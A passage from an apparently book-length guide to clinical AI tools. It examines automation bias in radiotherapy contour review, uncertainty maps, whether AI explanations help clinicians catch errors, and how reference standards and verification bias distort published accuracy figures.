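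The effect on treatment was smaller than might be expected from these figures. The misplaced pieces were typically 1.4% of the target volume, and radiotherapy plans add a safety margin around the target. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the pieces would have received an effective dose below 95% before the physicians corrected the worse algorithm's outlines, and 23% afterwards. With a 7 mm margin, the figure after correction was 8%. A wider margin protects against uncorrected errors but exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, which adaptive treatment is meant to avoid.

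Contour errors that fall in a different place at each session will partly cancel out over a course of treatment, but this is less likely if the software errs in the same direction each time. Åström, Sibolt and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* that AI algorithms consistently underestimated the bladder target, so staff had to adjust the contours to cover it.

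The 70% figure probably should not be applied to a kidney. Guberina and colleagues deliberately chose places where the algorithms disagreed, and they worked at a single hospital. The target was also harder to see than an organ, because it can include tissue with microscopic spread that no scan shows. By the grades used earlier, part of such an outline cannot be checked by eye. The drafts came from software that aligns two scans, in two cases with the help of AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum, and not from an AI that draws the target directly. No physician drew the target from scratch, so the study cannot show that a poor draft is worse than no draft. It does show that physicians can look at an error, with the correct answer beside it on the scan, and leave most of it uncorrected.

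In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, physicians' contours agreed more closely when they started from an AI draft than when they drew by hand. That may be an improvement, since differences between physicians are a known problem in radiotherapy. But physicians will also agree if they all leave the same error in the AI draft, so agreement alone cannot show that contours are right.

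### When reviewers edit less

In an experiment, researchers can measure a reviewer's errors because they know the true position of the line. A working department usually doesn't know it, but can measure how much its staff change the AI's contours. Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues did this in *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring* for more than 400 patients treated in 2023 and 2024. They compared each AI contour with the version that staff finally approved, using surface Dice, a variant of the Dice score that measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a small distance of each other. A score near 1 means that staff hardly changed the AI's contour.

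In 13 of 14 structures, the four radiographers edited the AI contours less in routine work than staff had during commissioning. For the brain, only one of the four still made corrections similar to those at commissioning. Doolan and colleagues interpret rising overlap between the AI contours and the edited ones as a sign of automation bias. After they showed the radiographers the interim results in July 2024, one radiographer's average overlap score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days, which means this person was editing far more.

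Such a rapid change suggests that the earlier editing reflected habit more than contour quality, but it does not prove that the earlier contours were wrong. Staff may edit less because they have learned which differences do not affect the dose, and the College warns against unnecessary edits that only make a contour look more human. The radiographer may also have over-corrected after the feedback. To separate these explanations, the department would need an independent reference for at least some patients. Rising overlap is therefore a good reason to investigate, and it is easy to measure because the department already has both versions of every contour.

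### Maps of the software's uncertainty

If reviewers cannot give every slice the same attention, software might direct them to where its contours are most likely to be wrong. An uncertainty map colours each voxel by how uncertain its classification as part of the organ is. One way to produce a map is to train several models on different portions of the data and find where their results differ. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model many times with random parts of it switched off.

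*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) used the first method, with ten models. Four experienced oncologists corrected AI contours of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients, then corrected the same original contours at least four weeks later with an uncertainty map over the scan. Three worked 14% to 33% faster the second time, saving roughly one to two minutes per patient, and the fourth reported no change.

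For the prostate, the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels in the areas where the models agreed when they had the maps. This was the main change, although the researchers had expected the maps to draw attention to the uncertain areas. There was no clear pattern for the rectum. With the maps, the oncologists as a group were slightly less confident in their prostate contours, though one of them became more confident in the contours of both organs.

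Fewer edits in the confident areas are an improvement only if the contours there are correct. All ten models may agree on a wrong line, particularly if they were trained on similar patients, and the map will then draw the reviewer's attention away from it. The oncologists' comments also mentioned a drawback, that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. The study did not measure whether the final contours were more accurate. The session with the map always came second, so some of the time saved may have come from practice.

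*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover study in which nine physicians rated AI outlines of infected areas on spinal MRI scans. When they also saw a map of the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from about 45 to 39 seconds. In the third of patients with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1% of pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. The map also flagged the area the AI got wrong in four of five obvious failures.

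Higher trust is a doubtful measure of success because trust should rise for good outlines and fall for bad ones, and the researchers had chosen a third of the cases from those with the poorest outlines. The physicians also rated the outlines slightly higher for quality when they saw a map, although the map does not change the outline. Duan and colleagues suggest that cases with low uncertainty could go to automated measurement and the rest to senior review. At their chosen threshold, about one in ten of the cases that passed would still have had an unreliable outline.

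Uncertainty maps may work better for choosing which patients need a slow review. A congress report from ESTRO (2025), the European radiotherapy society, describes a test on 20 patients, half of whom had metal artefacts on their scans. AI contours of the mouth were less accurate in those patients, and uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, a study of throat tumours, uncertainty correctly predicted contour quality in 86.6% of cases. Both results support treating high uncertainty as a warning, but low uncertainty is weaker evidence that a contour can safely go unreviewed.

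### Checks that do not depend on the model's own confidence

*Automated confidence estimation in deep learning auto‐segmentation for brain organs at risk* states that a model's own probabilities are typically poorly calibrated. It cites recommendations that a checking tool should be independent of the model that drew the contour.

One independent approach is to look for outliers. In *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024) built a detector for the head and neck from 490 sets of accurate contours. It flags a new contour that differs too much from them, which suits errors such as a missing slice or a stray fragment. It may also flag correct contours in a patient with unusual anatomy and miss a wrong contour with an ordinary shape and position.

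Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, observed two clinicians and then simulated the review of contours for 42 patients with head and neck cancer. They found that error detection could save time only if clinicians spent about as long on each slice as they do now and the department accepted some loss of contour quality.

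Another approach, reverse classification accuracy, estimates the Dice score of a new contour when nobody has drawn a reference for it. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, introduced it with the following steps:

1. The usual software outlines the organs on a new patient's scan.
2. A second program learns to outline those organs from this one scan, treating the new contour as if it were correct.
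3. The second program outlines the organs on a set of older scans for which experts have already drawn reference contours.
4. The computer calculates a Dice score for each older scan and takes the highest as its estimate for the new contour.

The idea is that a program can learn to find a liver from one correct contour, but not from one that leaves out half of the liver. Suppose the program learns from one contour and then scores 0.55, 0.71 and 0.88 on three older scans. The estimated score for that contour is 0.88. If it learns from another contour and scores 0.28, 0.31 and 0.42, the estimate is 0.42, and a person should check that contour. The method uses the highest score rather than the average because a program that has learned from a single patient will do badly on patients who look very different, even if its one example was perfect.

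Valindria and colleagues found that the estimates tracked the real scores at least to some extent for several organs and contouring methods. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the group's most successful version warps the new scan and its contour onto each older scan. A newer version, *ConfIC-RCA* (2025), saves computing time by using models that work from a few examples without fresh training.

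A good contour may get a low estimate if none of the older scans comes from a patient reasonably similar to the new one. The estimate also has the weaknesses of the Dice score, so even a perfect estimate would be 0.99 for the bladder outline with the one-centimetre bite. Reverse classification accuracy therefore seems best suited to finding gross failures among thousands of scans that nobody will inspect, as in large research projects, and cannot replace the slice-by-slice check before radiotherapy.

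### What a visible result earns

A visible contour gives the physician a chance to correct an error before it reaches the patient, which the invented ECG tool's message does not. This is a good reason to let her use contouring software that sometimes fails. But hospitals should not buy less accurate software on the assumption that she will correct its contours, because the bladder study suggests that the final contour depends heavily on the first one. They should compare products by the accuracy of their unedited contours and by the dose errors that remain after review.

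Physicians also need to remain able to contour scans by hand. Nearly half of the respondents in *Contouring in transition* worried that AI contouring could weaken trainees' understanding of anatomy on scans, and the College suggests that clinicians may need to deliberately contour some cases by hand. If they do this before seeing the AI's version, the department also gets a small set of contours that the software has not influenced, which it can use to evaluate both the software and the people who review its work.

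## Whether an explanation can replace a check

When clinicians cannot check an AI result by eye, such as a positive ECG message, they often ask for an explanation instead. They hope that seeing why the tool reached its answer will help them tell whether the answer is right. Several experiments have tested this, and in most, explanations did little to help clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

### What the main kinds of explanation reveal

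*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the two most common kinds of explanation in dermatology were similar past images and Grad-CAM heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer.

Grad-CAM uses the internal workings of the model. An image model detects simple patterns first and combines them into more complex ones, layer by layer. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern is present. To make a heat map for pneumonia, the software takes three steps:

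1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the values in a feature map rose slightly, and averages this over the grid. The average is that map's weight.
2. It multiplies every feature map by its weight and adds the maps together, square by square.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Heat in a square = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …), where w is a map's weight and A is its value in that square

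Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a square over the lower right lung, their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the square is colored red. Over the shoulder, the values are 1 and 5, which gives −0.5, and the square stays dark. The physician learns that something in the lower right lung raised the pneumonia score, but not what it was or whether it is pneumonia. The location is also rough, because the grid in common designs is only seven squares by seven.

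Feature weights similarly explain the results of tools that use a patient's record. Suppose a sepsis tool puts a patient's risk at 30%, when the average is 10%. The display might attribute 12 of the extra 20 percentage points to a high lactate level, 6 to a fast heart rate and 2 to age. The physician can look up the lactate and may find that the value is a week old. But she cannot check whether it should account for 12 points, and the weights often only approximate a model too complicated to read directly.

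The other two kinds of explanation are similar past cases with the same label as the prediction, and written reasons from a language model. The written reasons may not come from the model that made the prediction. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made each diagnosis and GPT-4V, a language model, wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Such reasons may support the diagnosis well, but they don't show how the classifier reached it.

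### Whether heat maps are faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this without physicians. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the numbers a model had learned with random ones, which ruins its predictions, and redrew the heat maps. A map that depends on what the model learned should change a great deal. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from some other methods hardly changed, so they would look just as sensible on a model that had learned nothing.

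Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-ray models in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They also tested whether the maps highlighted the abnormality and whether two models trained for the same task produced similar maps. All eight methods failed at least one test.

A hospital could reasonably refuse a heat map that fails such tests, but even a faithful explanation may not help the physician. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) studied a system for reading retinal scans. Its explanation is faithful almost by design, because one algorithm colours features such as fluid on the scan and a second works out the diagnosis from those features. Thirty optometrists each assessed 30 cases, ten without AI, ten with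 the AI's diagnosis, and ten with the diagnosis and the coloured overlay.

The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis and 68% when the overlay was added. But they trusted the AI more with the overlay. These figures exaggerate the harm in ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong or ambiguous. Even so, the drop with the overlay came from the cases the AI got right, where agreement fell from 199 of 210 answers to 174.

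In one of those cases the AI correctly reported a normal eye, but the overlay coloured a small patch as a possible membrane on the retina. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed the membrane. On closely matched scans without the overlay, no more than two departed from "normal". They could all see the patch, but seeing it did not tell them whether it amounted to disease. (Carmichael and colleagues accept that their reference standard was imperfect, so some of the seven may have had a point.)

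### The argument that only verification helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

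In their main example, an AI has to say whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the user must either solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws a path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path herself. She accepts the paths that cross no walls and solves only the mazes where the AI's path fails. She and the AI can then outperform the AI alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is. It doesn't matter how the AI found the path.

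Checking the AI's path can show that the maze has a way out, but not that it has none. If the path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out, and an AI that answers "no" has no path to draw. Similarly, a fracture tool's negative results give clinicians no red box to inspect.

Whether an explanation lets a user verify an answer depends on the task as well as the style of explanation. If a user wants to know where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to pan the film. A heat map on a chest X-ray seems closer to the film review, because it can highlight a plausible-looking area when the diagnosis is wrong and an odd area when the diagnosis is right.

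Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three were unclear because people achieved the same kind of gain when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This striking pattern is weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they could already see the published results. Only one of the 29 comparisons, on sepsis treatment, is medical. The five successes come from a maze task, trivia and other question-answering tasks.

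The argument would be weaker if an explanation that nobody could use to verify the answer still produced complementary performance where the bare answer did not, or if an explanation that made checking easy didn't help. Fok and Weld make a testable prediction about an AI that picks the closest of three exits. They expect that showing a path to its choice won't help, because the user can't tell whether the other exits are closer, but that showing the shortest paths to all three will.

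They also accept that an explanation can help by exposing a blatant error, such as a lung cancer prediction based on a mark outside the lung. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters could credit many successes to either verification or the exposure of an error.

### What an explanation would have to do for the ECG message

An explanation helps a physician judge an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. A positive message from the invented ECG tool is right 14.9% of the time. Suppose the message came with an explanation that looked convincing for 80% of the true positives and 80% of the false alarms. A convincing explanation would then leave the chance of a weak heart pump at 14.9%, even if it made the physician more confident.

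If the explanation looked convincing for only 40% of the false alarms, it would be worth reading. Among the 1,710 positive messages, 204 true positives and 582 false alarms would have convincing explanations, so a convincing explanation would raise the chance that a positive message is correct to 204 / 786, or 26%. In the maze, by contrast, a wrong "yes" can never come with a valid path.

The usual kinds of explanation would probably not separate true positives from false alarms very well on an ECG:

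| Explanation added to the invented tool's positive message | What the physician could check | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map over part of the heartbeat | That the bright area is a heartbeat and not electrical noise | Whether that shape means a weak heart pump |
| Weights for inputs such as age and heart rate | That the inputs are correct | Whether they deserve those weights |
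| Tracings from past patients with weak hearts | That echocardiograms confirmed those diagnoses | Whether this tracing resembles theirs in the way that matters |
| Written reasons | That the features in the text are on the tracing | Whether those features are enough for the diagnosis |

Each of these could help her reject a message that is based on noise or on the wrong age. She would still need the echocardiogram to check the other messages.

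### Experiments with explained and unexplained advice

Explanations should be most valuable when a model is systematically wrong, because a clinician who sees the model using the wrong information can ignore its result. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, then judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

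Each clinician was to see three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and the AI changed it as follows:

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
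| Systematically biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, they would have recovered less than two thirds of the lost points.

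A later experiment compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, a local explanation because it concerns that particular image. The others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the diagnosis, a global explanation because it concerns how the tool reaches that diagnosis in general. Each physician read eight cases, and the advice was wrong in two of them.

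When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have checked it less, which helps when the tool is usually right.

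The experiment did not include a group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show that either kind of explanation is better than none. Three radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate a good tool, and real heat maps may be messier. Physicians' accuracy differed between the two kinds of explanation, but their ratings of how useful the advice was did not clearly differ. Asking clinicians which display they prefer may therefore be a poor way for a hospital to find out which one works.

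Comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations suggest that heat maps and feature weights add very little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

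*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment with 121 participants. Their average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 whether the display gave feature weights, similar examples or the tool's performance figures. For catching infections, showing the tool's record seems to have worked about as well as explaining its answer.

### Written reasons from language models

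A language model's reasons can connect the findings to the diagnosis, which a heat map cannot do. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that tested whether this helps. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. Each physician saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms: with only the model's confidence, with a heat map, with similar images, or with written reasons.

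The bare prediction raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points lower accuracy with the written reasons to 4.4 points higher, so the study does not establish that the reasons did harm. But it gives hospitals little reason to pay extra for them.

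Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues are probably too generous in interpreting this as resilience. Without AI, the physicians named the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They also left many of the AI's correct predictions unused. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians were right in only about a third.

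The same study included 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Written reasons made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, written reasons raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the bare prediction. When the AI was wrong, written reasons lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

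The written reasons did help physicians in one way, by giving them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. If this holds up in practice, it could be valuable, because a physician who knows she is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist, which the experiment did not allow.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed published cases from a set of 20 with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Accuracy in the step-by-step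 group was 12.2 points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their data give this only mixed support. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so radiologists in that group received correct diagnoses more often. They followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the short answer (25% to 31%). The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the output was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

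More explanation was not always better, either. When the first choice on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Perhaps the five diagnoses looked like a complete list, so the radiologists stopped thinking of others.

The result does not clearly refute Fok and Weld. The language model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so there was no complementary performance to explain. Radiologists could also use the images to check some of the steps, such as a statement that the scan shows a mass behind the eye.

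### Comparison images as a verification aid

If explanations help only by letting physicians verify the AI's answer, developers could try to build aids for that purpose. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested one for chest X-rays. After the AI suggests a diagnosis, the software displays four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The physician compares them with her own patient's X-ray and decides whether they match. The examples show her what the disease looks like but don't explain how the model works.

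Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each type of assistance. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Assistance | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis with comparison images | 69% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with a heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
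| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Solomon and colleagues give the overall accuracy with comparison images as 70%, but this matches only the accuracy for cases the AI got right. Weighting the results for cases the AI got right and wrong by how often each occurred gives an overall accuracy of about 55% for comparison images, and 52% for both the heat map and the bare diagnosis. The figures for cases the AI got right have a margin of about plus or minus 12 points, so the three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

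The comparison images looked more helpful among physicians who reported low confidence. These physicians' accuracy was about 30% with comparison images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. But they rated their confidence after seeing the assistance, which may have changed who felt unsure, so the three groups are not strictly comparable.

Comparison images made no difference when the AI was wrong, which is when they should help most. This is possibly because the software retrieves only examples of the AI's own diagnosis. If the AI wrongly suggests fluid around the lung, the physician sees four X-rays with fluid and may well find a resemblance. The three-exit maze suggests that a better design would also show her confirmed examples of the main alternatives, but none of these experiments tested that. Even a good version would be limited to diseases with visible signs, and would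 probably do little for the ECG message.

### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think medicine can do without explanations if a tool is reliable. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that physicians already work this way with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully knowing why it helps. They had evidence that the drugs worked, and London would require the same evidence for an AI tool on its specific intended task.

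Durán and Jongsma take a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a physician can be justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, and that she can judge that reliability from validation, robustness tests, the record of past use and expert knowledge. This is close to what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust. Durán and Jongsma add that the physician must still deliberate about what to do with a reliable result.

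Defenders of critical engagement reply that a tool's track record describes groups of patients, while the physician has to decide about one. They say she needs reasons she can question in order to notice when that patient is an exception. Bjerring and Busch make a moral version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They worry that a physician who cannot explain a tool's recommendation cannot give her patient what the patient needs for a shared decision.

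In the experiments, seeing a tool's reasons mostly did not lead clinicians to reject more of its wrong advice, although it should have if the argument from exceptions is right. Image-based explanations recovered little or none of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and the radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

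A defender of explanations could fairly object that participants in these experiments saw only a fixed picture or text, which they could not question. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's list used interactive written reasons, although the tasks were multiple-choice questions outside medicine. The improvement in physicians' confidence with written reasons also supports the defenders' case. The value of reasons that clinicians can question is unproven, and the medical experiments have barely tested it.

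A model's record is harder to rely on than a drug's, because a model's accuracy can change with the scanner or the patients, while an aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital. The clinicians who trusted a biased model lost 11 points of accuracy, and explanations gave them little protection, so the remedy seems to be better testing of the tool.

Fok and Weld recommend "strategy-graded reliance", in which a person follows the AI when she expects it to do better than she would, given what she knows at the time. If she knows only how often each of them has been right, she will always follow the same one, and together they cannot be more accurate than the better of the two. To do better, she needs to know something about which cases the AI gets wrong.

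A record can supply that knowledge without an explanation if the hospital breaks the results down by type of patient and by type of answer, such as the invented ECG tool's positive and negative messages.

The evidence on accuracy favours London, and Durán and Jongsma, though mainly because the explanations tested so far have helped physicians so little. Experiments on accuracy cannot settle the moral argument, but a physician can give her patient honest reasons without knowing how the ECG tool works. She can say that about 15 in 100 people with this result have a weak heart, and that an ultrasound scan will show whether the patient is one of them.

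If a developer offers explanations as a safeguard, the hospital should ask for an experiment showing that clinicians caught more of the AI's errors with the explanations than without them. High ratings for trust or usefulness are not a substitute, since the optometrists trusted the AI more when they saw the overlay that made their diagnoses worse.

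## Judging the published evidence for a tool

A physician who cannot check a positive ECG message by eye, and gets little help from an explanation of it, has to fall back on the tool's record. Until a hospital has results of its own, that record consists of published studies and the vendor's file. Both tend to lead with a single accuracy figure, such as an AUC of 0.92. Before taking it seriously, the reader should ask:

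1. What counted as the truth, and for which patients did anyone establish it?
2. Who were the patients, and where were they treated?
3. Did the tool have information that existed only because a clinician already suspected the diagnosis?
4. Did patients fare better when clinicians used the tool?

It helps to keep to this order because, if the reference standard is poor, a large sample from many hospitals only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing.

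### What counted as the truth

Errors in the reference standard distort a tool's measured accuracy, and even small error rates matter a great deal when the condition is rare. In a study of 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have weak hearts, a perfect ECG tool would flag exactly those 300. But if the people reading the echocardiograms wrongly record a weak heart in 2% of the other 9,700, the study will contain 194 false cases that the tool appears to miss, and its measured sensitivity will be 300 / 494, or 61%.

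A tool trained on experts' labels may repeat the experts' mistakes. If the same experts also label the test cases, the study will count those mistakes as correct answers.

| Reference standard | Error it brings in | Effect on the tool's figures |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's reading | The expert's own misses and habits | The tool looks wrong when it finds something the expert missed |
| A panel of experts | Individual slips partly cancel out, but shared blind spots remain | The tool looks right wherever it shares the blind spot |
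| Tissue, from a biopsy or surgery | Usually the firmest answer, but only for patients whom somebody chose to biopsy | Cancers that nobody suspected go uncounted, so sensitivity looks too high |
| Follow-up | Patients move away, and a late cancer may be new rather than missed | Short follow-up hides the tool's misses, while very long follow-up can add false ones |
| Billing codes or treatment orders | The condition counts only if a clinician recognised it | The tool gets credit for predicting what clinicians did |

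*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study in 2019 of 23 managers at a large American hospital, all radiology physicians, who were considering AI tools. The managers began with the reported accuracy, then looked up who had supplied the labels used as the reference standard, which developers call "ground truth", and how experienced those people were. Five tools looked good enough to try on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed the managers.

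| Tool | Developer's accuracy | Developer's reference standard | Hospital's reference standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists | Taken further |
| Brain tumour outline | 0.79 to 0.91 (overlap score) | One expert's outline, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Taken further |
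| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Taken further |
| Cancer on a mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue, or a diagnosis at one year | One radiologist in most cases | Unclear |

When the managers looked for an explanation, they found that experts had labelled the mammograms without seeing the patients' earlier images. The developers wanted a fair comparison with the software, but a radiologist who worked that way in practice would be committing malpractice. The bone age developers may have used different standards from the hospital's. The managers then checked their own labels and found that their specialists disagreed about those too. One of them said they didn't know whether the radiologist was right.

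For the two breast tools, the hospital had used a weaker standard than the developers. If the tool and one radiologist disagree about a lesion that nobody has biopsied, there is no way to tell from the pilot which of them is wrong. Poor agreement was therefore rather weak evidence against these tools.

The managers went ahead with the tools for which a firm answer was hardest to get. This was sensible for chest X-rays, because the tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so a false alarm did little harm. For brain tumours, one manager argued that the current method was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. That argument is weaker, because the current method's faults are not evidence that the new tool is good.

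Lebovitz and colleagues conclude more broadly that labels record experts' verdicts but not how the experts reached them, such as by comparing old images or considering the patient's history. A later version for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), recommends looking past performance reports to the ground truth. A hospital should ask who made the labels, what information they had, how often they agreed, and how many labels a more definitive test later confirmed.

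### Which patients had the reference test

Even with an excellent reference standard, a study can mismeasure a tool's accuracy if only some patients get the reference test. Physicians order echocardiograms mainly for patients they are worried about, and a positive AI result is a reason to worry. When the tool's result affects who gets the reference test, the resulting error in measured accuracy is called verification bias.

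Suppose the hospital with the invented ECG tool sends all 1,710 patients with positive messages for echocardiograms. It also scans a random 20% of the 8,290 with negative messages and finds 9 of the 45 missed cases.

| Message from the invented tool | Weak heart pump | No weak heart pump | Patients scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (all scanned) | 255 | 1,455 | 1,710 |
| Negative (one in five scanned) | 9 | 1,649 | 1,658 |
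| Total | 264 | 3,104 | 3,368 |

A researcher who uses this table uncorrected will report a sensitivity of 255 / 264, or 96.6%, because the table omits 36 of the patients the tool missed. The reported specificity will be 1,649 / 3,104, or 53.1%. The invented tool's true sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. If the hospital had scanned nobody with a negative message, the apparent sensitivity would have been 100%.

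To correct the error, the researcher counts each scanned patient with a negative message five times, since only one in five patients with a negative message had the scan. The 9 missed cases become 45 and the 1,649 true negatives become 8,245. Sensitivity is then 255 / (255 + 45), or 85%, and specificity is 8,245 / (8,245 + 1,455), also 85%. Statisticians call this the Begg and Greenes correction.

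The predictive values needed no correction. In the scanned patients, 14.9% of positive messages and 99.5% of negative ones were right, the same as in the full group, because each percentage is calculated only from patients who received the same message. This is another reason for physicians to look for predictive values.

The correction works only if the scanned patients represent the unscanned ones. Suppose physicians had scanned the 20% who were most breathless, and that group included 27 of the 45 missed cases. Multiplying by five would give 135 missed cases and a sensitivity of 255 / 390, or 65%, which is far too low. The researcher would need to know why each patient had a scan and weight the breathless patients and the well ones separately.

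Chance matters too. A random fifth of the patients could easily have included anywhere from 4 to 14 of the missed cases, which would put the corrected sensitivity between about 93% and 78%. A study should therefore state how many patients with negative results had the reference test, who chose them, and how uncertain the corrected figure is. (A hospital faces the same problem when it audits unflagged patients after launch.)

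### Who the patients were

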